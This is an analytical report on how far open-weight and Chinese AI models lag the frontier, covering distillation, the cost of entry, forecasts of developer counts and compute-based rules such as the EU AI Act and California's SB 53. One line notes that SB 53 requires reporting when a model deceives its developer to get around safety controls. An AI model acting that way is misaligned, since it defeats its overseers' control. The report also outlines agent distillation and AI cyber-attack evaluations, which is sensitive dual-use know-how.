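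In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark suits only one era, so one set of tests cannot measure how far open models lag behind closed ones over several years. They chose separate tests for the eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading company jumped ahead with a new kind of model, and others then learned to copy it. The time open models took to match the era's first closed model halved from one era to the next.

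This is good evidence that new kinds of models spread faster than they used to. But it does not show that followers are getting closer to the frontier, because by the time a follower matches the first model of an era, the leader has usually released better ones. *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag at every target score and finds that it has grown since R1 came out in January 2025.

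Developers' own tests are the least reliable. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3 three months behind the best American models, but a reader could conclude from the results published by Moonshot, its developer, that it was about level with them. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counts 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5.

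### Long tasks

Followers might lag further on long agentic tasks, because these require training environments that followers may not have and reliable planning over hundreds of steps. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, first with 70 separate cyber tasks and then with simulated company networks that an agent must break into from start to finish. Breaking into one of the networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

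On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. On the 32-step attack, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber work. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

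A newer open-weight model has since done better. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that the two models did about equally well on three new and better-defended networks, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic's model dates from June 2026. Moonshot's became available in October, and its weights followed in November. This lag of four to five months on long tasks is no greater than the lag on short ones.

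Open-weight agents seem to be further behind on office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that needed broader judgment, while open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. So the extra lag seems to depend less on a task's length than on whether developers have trained their models for that kind of work. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate the size of the extra lag.

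### Models that leaders keep to themselves

Raschka's figures compare publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Followers also keep models private for a while, so the lag between developers differs from the lag between releases only by the difference in their waiting times. If Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working 60 days before its release, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro working 30 days before publishing the weights (both invented figures), the 64-day lag between releases would mean that Moonshot was 94 days behind.

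Followers can also get less help when a developer does not release a model. They cannot train on its outputs, and they may not know which of its abilities to aim for.

### Published methods and staff who move

Followers can learn from a published paper how a method works and how much it helped, but the paper usually leaves out the failed experiments, much of the training data and the software that keeps a large training run going. Followers have to work these out themselves, which may be why MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, as Epoch AI points out.

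Leaders also benefit from published research, so followers gain ground only if they learn more from leaders than leaders learn from them. DeepSeek published a form of compressed attention and the method of scoring each reinforcement learning attempt against its group, and American companies are free to use both. Epoch AI argues that a method that makes everyone equally more efficient does not change a tenfold gap in compute.

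A researcher who changes jobs can bring some of the knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and which settings work in very large runs. This knowledge goes out of date as the old employer's methods change, and the researcher cannot bring the old employer's chips, customer data or thousands of training environments.

Researchers move both ways between leading labs and followers, but leaders can pay more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves probably help followers in Silicon Valley more than those in China, but there are no good estimates of how many months sooner these moves let followers catch up.

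### Knowing that a result is possible

Before OpenAI announced o1, a company that put a large part of its compute into training a model to reason at length risked getting nothing useful from it. Afterwards, other companies knew the approach worked, and several released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the basic result in about two weeks.

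A few public hints can take a follower far, as a case from biology shows. When DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outsiders learned what was possible but saw only the broad outline of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. The team lacked the design details that accounted for the ten-point gap.

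Followers that know what to aim for still have to do the training. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new run might take, and the leader also improves in that time. The wait can be shorter if the follower already has a good pretrained model. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, using the same base model. According to noze, Z.ai attributes every gain to further training after pretraining.

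### Open weights

Open weights save a follower more compute in one step than any other route, because whoever downloads a model gets the result of its pretraining without repeating it. DeepSeek trained R1 from its V3 model using only about 5% of the chip time that training V3 had taken, and another company could have downloaded V3 and tried the same.

*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a view from unnamed people that DeepSeek publishes a base model close to the frontier and other Chinese companies keep up by post-training it. That could be true of some companies, but Moonshot can't simply have reused the parameters of DeepSeek's latest model, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4.

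Followers also cannot tell from a model's parameters how to make the next model. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires of an open source model. Someone who downloads a model can adapt it but cannot repeat the training with ten times the compute. Because the strongest American models are closed, open weights mostly help weaker followers catch up with stronger followers, and cannot by themselves bring anyone level with the leaders.

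### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower learn from closed models. Strictly, it means training a model to match the probabilities that a stronger model gives to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text output, so followers train on that.

To distil an agent, a follower needs records of complete jobs. It might collect 100,000 bugs from public software projects, pay for access to the leader's model, and have that model work on each bug in a scaffold that saves every tool call and result. The follower throws out the attempts that fail the tests. It then trains its own model to predict what the leader's model wrote at each step, given everything that came before. In this way, the follower's model can learn when to search a project, how to respond to an error message, and when to stop.

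These examples can make later reinforcement learning much more productive. If examples from a stronger model raise the success rate on a task from one in a thousand to one in ten, the share of eight-attempt groups that contain the required mix of successes and failures rises from under 1% to 57%. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) is sceptical of larger claims for distillation but agrees that it is an excellent way to get a model started on reasoning.

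Distillation takes fairly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's calculation. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, if each of its alleged 10 million exchanges contained 10,000 tokens. That would be half a percent of the 20 trillion tokens NVIDIA used to pretrain the model described earlier.

Small models learn less of what the teacher can do. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. The student is also trained only on situations the follower thought to ask about, so it can do well on popular tests and badly elsewhere. Distillation doesn't give the follower the environments and graders that produced the teacher's skills. Epoch AI thinks followers will probably still need large-scale reinforcement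 learning of their own to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions. They also allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another supplier when one blocked them.

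Many of the skills allegedly copied are ones that agents need. The agencies accuse MiniMax of copying skills in software engineering and step-by-step reasoning for its M2 model, and StepFun of copying coding and agentic skills. They describe distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

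The advisory lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but both came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated V3 and R1, and the agencies may mean the updated versions. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. That is enough time to use the data in post-training, but Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining before Fable 5 came out.

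Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. The officials' defence concerns the legitimacy of distillation and does not address the alleged use of resellers and shared accounts to get around restrictions.

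### How much distillation explains

People disagree more about how much distillation helped than about whether it happened. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed much of the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Chinese progress would not slow much without access to American models.

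Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese developers, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of tokens taken cannot show this, because a billion tokens could be the most valuable part of a model's training or a minor addition to data the company already had.

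Epoch AI used published models to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Distilling R1 into smaller models reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA Diamond and a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the subject. For broad capability, Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but not remove it.

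On this evidence, distillation is probably an important shortcut in post-training, but no one has shown that it is the "critical core". A better test would come if American companies managed to block it. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, the lag should then grow noticeably within a model generation or two. If it is one factor among several, the lag should grow only a little, mostly on the agentic skills that Chinese companies are accused of copying.

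### What short lags say about compute

Chinese companies have stayed close behind their American competitors with far fewer chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This could mean that compute matters little, or that followers can manage with less because leaders with more compute have already done much of the work.

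The rates of algorithmic progress given earlier allow a rough check. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower four months behind needs 1.8 times less compute than the leader did. The table shows the reduction for longer lags and faster rates.

| Lag | Efficiency improves 6× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8× | 2.5× | 3.9× |
| 7 months | 2.8× | 5.0× | 11× |
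| 9 months | 3.8× | 8.0× | 22× |

The sixfold rate comes from a study that left out distilled models. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's training compute should be about 15 months behind. The 16-fold and 60-fold rates are MIRI's estimates for followers, which include whatever help they get from leaders. At the 60-fold rate, the same company would still be almost seven months behind.

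R1 was only 4.3 months behind o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. None of the three rates can account for a tenfold saving in so short a time. The guess for o1 may be too high, or OpenAI may have finished its model long before releasing it. The first model of a new kind may also waste a lot of compute that followers can easily save. Another possible explanation is that compute matters little, but then it would be odd that followers with good researchers never get ahead. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, with Chinese models 4 to 14 months behind.

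The gap in training compute may also be smaller than the gap in chips. Leaders use many of their chips to serve customers, and Chinese companies have obtained some chips despite the restrictions. US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, and DeepSeek's report on V4 does not identify the chips used. A short lag under chip restrictions therefore does not show what a company could do without advanced chips.

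But compute alone is not enough. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's best open-weight model was 175 days behind at release, while Moonshot's was 64. Unless distillation explains the whole difference, Moonshot must have strengths that a company can't quickly acquire with money and chips.

The evidence fits the view that followers depend on leaders better than the view that compute matters little. Followers also do original research, and leaders use some of it, but most of the routes described here work only while someone else is ahead. If Birch drew level with Alder, it would have to find new methods by itself, and with a tenth of Alder's R&D compute it would soon fall behind again.

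## How many actors can build capable agents

A company can sell a capable agent without training a model. It can also further train an open-weight model, train its own model that is some months behind the leaders, or try to build the best model in the world. The costs of these options differ by a factor of more than a million, so the number of possible builders depends on how much of the agent they build themselves.

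### Four kinds of builder

Frontier developers train models that can do things no earlier model could. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Even companies that can pay for that many chips have trouble getting them. Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI considers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta the five developers with the most compute. By late 2026, the strongest public models came only from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

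Training a near-frontier model from scratch costs a few hundred million to a few billion dollars, by the calculation below, and requires tens of thousands of chips in one place for months and engineers who can keep such a large run going. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. But that list is a poor guide to who can build a capable agent now, because it includes Inflection, most of whose staff Microsoft hired in 2024, and omits DeepSeek, whose R1 was only months behind the frontier with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A rough count for late 2026 could include the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation, plus ByteDance, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, xAI and Mistral. That makes about a dozen developers besides the three leaders, though some are well behind them.

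Training an open-weight model further is far cheaper. H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to an index of completed rentals in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the 147,000 chip-hours that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 would cost about $400,000, enough to rent 100 chips for two months. The largest open models need more chips to fit in memory. Updating all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill about 560 H100s. Renting those chips for two months would cost $2.2 million, though methods that train only a small add-on to the model need much less.

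Thousands of companies, universities and government bodies could afford this. They usually lack good tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and they depend on a few developers continuing to publish strong models. The number that do it well is unknown. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, points to a dashboard that tracks downloads and derivatives of open models, but a derivative can be anything from a model that went through a serious training run to a compressed copy.

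Someone who builds only a scaffold needs a programmer and money for tokens. A working scaffold can fit in 100 lines of code, so the scarce inputs are customers, knowledge of their work, and a model supplier that won't raise prices or cut off access. Nobody can count these builders reliably, but demand for models to build on is large. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March 2026.

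### The cost of entry

Take a newcomer that wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice a large run might achieve 40% of that. The run then takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

or about 32,000 chips for three months. At $2 an hour, it costs $139 million. At the October price of $2.74 it costs $190 million, and at $3.53, the median advertised price that EconoTimes reports for the same week, $245 million.

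Newer chips don't change the total cost much. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100, so the run would take about 31 million chip-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation of chips in November 2026, so the run would cost $168 million. That median includes a consumer graphics card, so the B200 alone probably costs more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the B200 at $9.52 an hour, which would bring the cost to $294 million. Calculating with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve any of these figures.

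The table shows what it would cost to match the same model later, at three rates of algorithmic progress, if rental prices stay the same.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Starting at $139 million: after 1 year | after 2 years | Starting at $190 million: after 1 year | after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $46 million | $15 million | $63 million | $21 million |
| 6× | $23 million | $3.9 million | $32 million | $5.3 million |
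| 16× | $8.7 million | $0.5 million | $12 million | $0.7 million |

An older forecast from CNAS, an American think tank, predicted that the cost of a fixed capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. That forecast included cheaper hardware as well as better methods, but renting hardware has lately become more expensive. Sarı's median rental price for the generation of chips that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs, and a newcomer may not find one at any reasonable price.

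The final training run is only part of the cost of building an agent. The next table gives possible budgets, in millions of dollars, for a developer that copies known methods and for one that does its own research.

| | Copies known methods | Does its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 190 | 190 |
| Failed and repeated runs | 38 | 95 |
| Experiments | 190 | 1,710 |
| Staff | 40 | 500 |
| Data and training environments | 30 | 500 |
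| Total | 488 | 2,995 |

The $1,710 million for experiments is based on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that a developer spends nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training. The other figures are invented, except for the cost of the final run. The data budgets may be too low, since Anson Ho writes for Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including reinforcement learning environments.

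Better methods make the first three items cheaper but don't reduce the cost of salaries or data. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the copying developer's total cost drops from $488 million to $140 million after one year and $82 million after two, when staff and data make up 86% of the total. The entry cost therefore falls much more slowly than the compute requirement, and a newcomer who waits two years gets a model that matches the frontier from two years earlier.

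### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image recognition model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which benefits the leaders with the largest budgets as well as actors with small ones.

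To see both effects together, imagine three developers that spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on each model. A new capability would cost $2 billion to reach with today's methods, and better methods divide that cost by six each year.

| | Cost of the capability | Developers that can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Now | $2 billion | none |
| After 1 year | $333 million | the largest |
| After 2 years | $56 million | the largest and the middle one |
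| After 3 years | $9 million | all three |

By the third year, the largest developer can spend $1 billion on a model that would have cost $216 billion with the original methods. It still has 100 times the effective compute of the smallest developer, which reaches each capability about 2.6 years later. The number of developers with any particular capability therefore keeps growing, but the largest developer always reaches new capabilities first.

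Pilz and colleagues start from three assumptions and then relax them. One is that budgets stay constant, which is false for the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If the largest developer in the example tripled its budget every year and the other budgets stayed constant, its advantage over the smallest would grow from 100-fold to 2,700-fold in three years.

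Another assumption is that everyone has the same methods. Developers keep many methods secret, and some published methods save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. Both facts help the leaders. If developers shared only half of a sixfold yearly gain (on a logarithmic scale), the compute a newcomer needs would fall about 2.4-fold a year, and the $190 million run would cost $32 million after two years instead of $5.3 million.

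Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Of their assumptions, this one is furthest from the situation in 2026. The smallest developer in the example can download a model only months behind the frontier instead of waiting 2.6 years. For most builders, access now depends more on whether other companies publish their models than on the falling cost of training.

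### The "meek models" argument

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even if their spending keeps growing. It starts from the 2022 scaling rule, under which each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 30% of the loss above a floor of 1.7. Each increase therefore lowers the loss by a smaller amount than the one before.

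They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a model, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and methods become 2.8 times as efficient. The table is calculated from these figures, assuming $1,000 buys 10^20 FLOP at the start.

| Years | Leader's spending | Meek model's loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Difference |
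|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The leader's advantage over the low-budget developer peaks after about 3.3 years. By year 15, the leader spends 200 million times as much as the low-budget developer, but its advantage is one sixth as large as at the peak. In a similar calculation, people who only want to run a model catch up faster because running costs fall faster than training costs.

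Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence in 2025. On a hard multiple-choice exam, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were closing in on the best models regardless of price. But when the researchers compared models by size, a rough proxy for training budget, the gap between small and large models seemed to stay constant or grow.

Some premises of Gundlach and colleagues' argument look weaker in late 2026. Renters no longer get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. The premise about spending has held up, since the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But the argument also assumes that loss tracks capability, and reinforcement learning has weakened that connection, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. Gundlach and colleagues were themselves unsure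 whether their result would hold for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which can give models skills that human text doesn't contain.

The argument also covers a long period. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year and rental prices stay level, a $190 million training run will cost $1,000 in about seven years. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that will take about eleven years.

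### Which measure of capability

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. It proves that if a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on an exam, the meek developer eventually catches up, as long as its effective compute keeps growing exponentially. If the measure has no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, given some conditions on the shape of the curve. Time horizon has no maximum and grows much faster than that, so the leader stays ahead on this measure.

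Both results can hold for the same pair of agents. Suppose a task has many steps, an agent must get every step right, and its chance of error is the same at each one. The invented figures below show a small and a large model at two dates.

| | Chance of an error per step | Success on a 20-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, earlier | 2% | 67% | 34 steps |
| Large model, earlier | 1% | 82% | 69 steps |
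| Small model, later | 0.2% | 96% | 346 steps |
| Large model, later | 0.05% | 99% | 1,386 steps |

The large model's lead on the 20-step task shrinks from 15 points to 3, but its lead in the longest task each model can handle grows from 35 steps to more than 1,000. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right, so she will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to give the agent longer and longer jobs and will keep noticing the difference.

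The number of adequate suppliers should therefore keep growing for agents that process invoices or fix routine bugs. For agents that run a research project for weeks, the leaders can stay ahead as long as they can afford to outspend everyone else. Their spending cannot grow 3.57-fold a year forever, because five years after the last row of the spending table it would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

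### Forecasts of how many models will pass a compute level

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off and 528 if it booms and spreads to more developers. The central forecast assumes that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. It counts only models that meet Epoch AI's notability criteria and treats all versions built on the same base model as one.

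Such forecasts are less informative about the number of developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's 2025 list. If developers still averaged 2.75 models each, as in that list, 235 models would come from about 85 developers. The true number would probably be lower, because the same companies keep adding models.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But they expect the number of models released each year with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to stay near 15, and the number with at least about a third to stay near 7. Models above a fixed level of compute thus become common, while the same few companies keep training the largest ones. The 15 models a year probably come from fewer than ten developers, since most large companies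 release more than one.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. This is a problem for using these forecasts to count capable developers, because a count of models above that level would miss some that advanced the frontier. The counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI had to infer the compute of many models from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2 when it tested the method, and it could not rule out that 22 more models had passed 10^25 FLOP.

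### Competition and the ownership of chips

High development costs favour companies with many customers. Say a developer spends $3 billion to create a model and $1 to process each million tokens. If customers use 10 trillion tokens a day for a year, development adds $0.82 to the cost of each million tokens. For a competitor with a tenth of the usage, it adds $8.20. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large company can also keep customers after its technical lead has gone, by building its model into products they already use.

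Open-weight models make it harder for developers to recover their development costs. A hosting company that downloads a comparable model pays nothing for its development and can charge little more than $1 per million tokens. The original developer can charge a premium only while its model is better. If its lead lasts four months, it has to recover the $3 billion in that time, which takes about $2.50 per million tokens instead of $0.82. A shorter lead makes it harder to pay for the next model.

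So far this pressure has not stopped the leaders from growing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion in August, when they also judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agentic tasks. Customers evidently still pay a lot for the best model, or for products built around it. The market may also have room for both open and closed models. Lambert expects open models to stay behind closed ones and complement them, for instance in agents that businesses adapt to their own work.

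Revenue affects how many actors can build capable agents because it pays for compute, which is why Fogelson and colleagues regard it as an especially important measure of capability. If customers stop paying more for better models, the leading developers can no longer finance exponential growth in spending, and smaller developers will have a smaller gap to close.

Chip ownership is less concentrated than one would expect from the list of leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20%. Both rent most of their chips from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google, which owned about a quarter of all AI computing power, both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. A chip owner can therefore influence which developers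 reach the frontier even when its own models are not the best. xAI, for example, may earn more from renting a data centre to Anthropic than from using it itself.

AI compute could quickly become more concentrated. Epoch AI considers a case where Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples every year. They would have about 80% within five years. But the total would be 243 times as large, and everyone else would still have almost 50 times as much compute as at the start. Two companies could therefore dominate the supply while many more become able to train what is now a frontier model. Epoch AI doubts that growth at this rate could last without dramatic changes in the economy, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

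### When a lead matters and when a fixed level is enough

In some kinds of competition, whoever has a slightly better model gets most of the reward. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of algorithmic trading, where a trader profits by being faster than other traders, and lawsuits, where a lawyer wins by beating the opponent's argument. A hundred companies might be able to build a good trading agent, but only the few with the best ones would make money from it. The others gain little as capabilities spread, because their rivals' agents improve too.

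In chess, how many actors can build a capable agent depends on the opponent. A program running on a cheap smartphone can beat the human world champion, so anyone who wants to beat people at chess has all the computing power they need, but beating the best chess program still requires a better program.

Cyber defence also depends on relative position, but defenders have limited time to use a lead. A defender who gets a better model first can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a similar one. The lead helps organisations more if they install repairs quickly. With a lead of four months, an organisation that installs them within 30 days is protected against the weaknesses the defender found, while one that takes six months is exposed for the last two months. Pilz and colleagues add that even after attackers have equally good models, defenders with many chips can keep an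 advantage by running more copies of their own.

The danger of misuse often depends on a model's absolute capability. A model that can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon is dangerous even if the newest models are much better. Pilz and colleagues warn that better models may not help defenders enough in such cases, because a cure can be harder to design than a toxin. But the number of dangerous actors also depends on how much compute each actor has. Fogelson and colleagues note that the number of targets an attacker can reach and the speed of an attack have no obvious maximum, so someone with a capable model and little compute can do less harm than someone who can run thousands of copies.

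For this kind of misuse, the count should include everyone who can run a near-frontier model, not just the dozen or so companies that can train one. Once one of those companies publishes the parameters of a model with a dangerous ability, anyone who can rent enough chips to run it has that ability. Holding Kimi K3's parameters at one byte each would take about 35 H100s, which cost around $100 an hour in total to rent at the October price.

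## What this means for oversight

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which AI models need oversight, because it has practical advantages. A developer can calculate it from a model's size and training data, and an inspector can check the result against chip records and electricity bills. The developer also knows roughly how much compute a run will take before starting it, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Governments can also restrict who buys the chips, because Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the advanced ones.

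These advantages matter less if developers can reach dangerous capabilities with little compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulation could become more diffuse and complex once larger pretraining runs stop being the main source of progress. It recommends increasing transparency and looking for other technical bottlenecks that regulators could use.

### The thresholds in force

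The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies above 10^26 FLOP.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against theft | Publish safety plans and reports on new models, report critical safety incidents |
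| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Models below the threshold | The European Commission can add them individually | Not covered |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission | The state legislature |

Under the EU's rules, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people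 or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Developers must report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that only the state's attorney general can seek fines.

An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Instead, the state's technology department will write a yearly report with recommendations, starting in 2027. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it will fall another sixfold for each year the legislature takes to act on a report.

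New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal bill could soon weaken all of the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state rules on AI development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it in Congress by early December.

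### Why a fixed threshold stops working

Suppose a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, so SB 53 covers it. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, another developer can train an equally dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP after about seven months, and with less than 10^25 after 23 months. By then, neither threshold would cover it.

Some models were below California's threshold from the start. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones.

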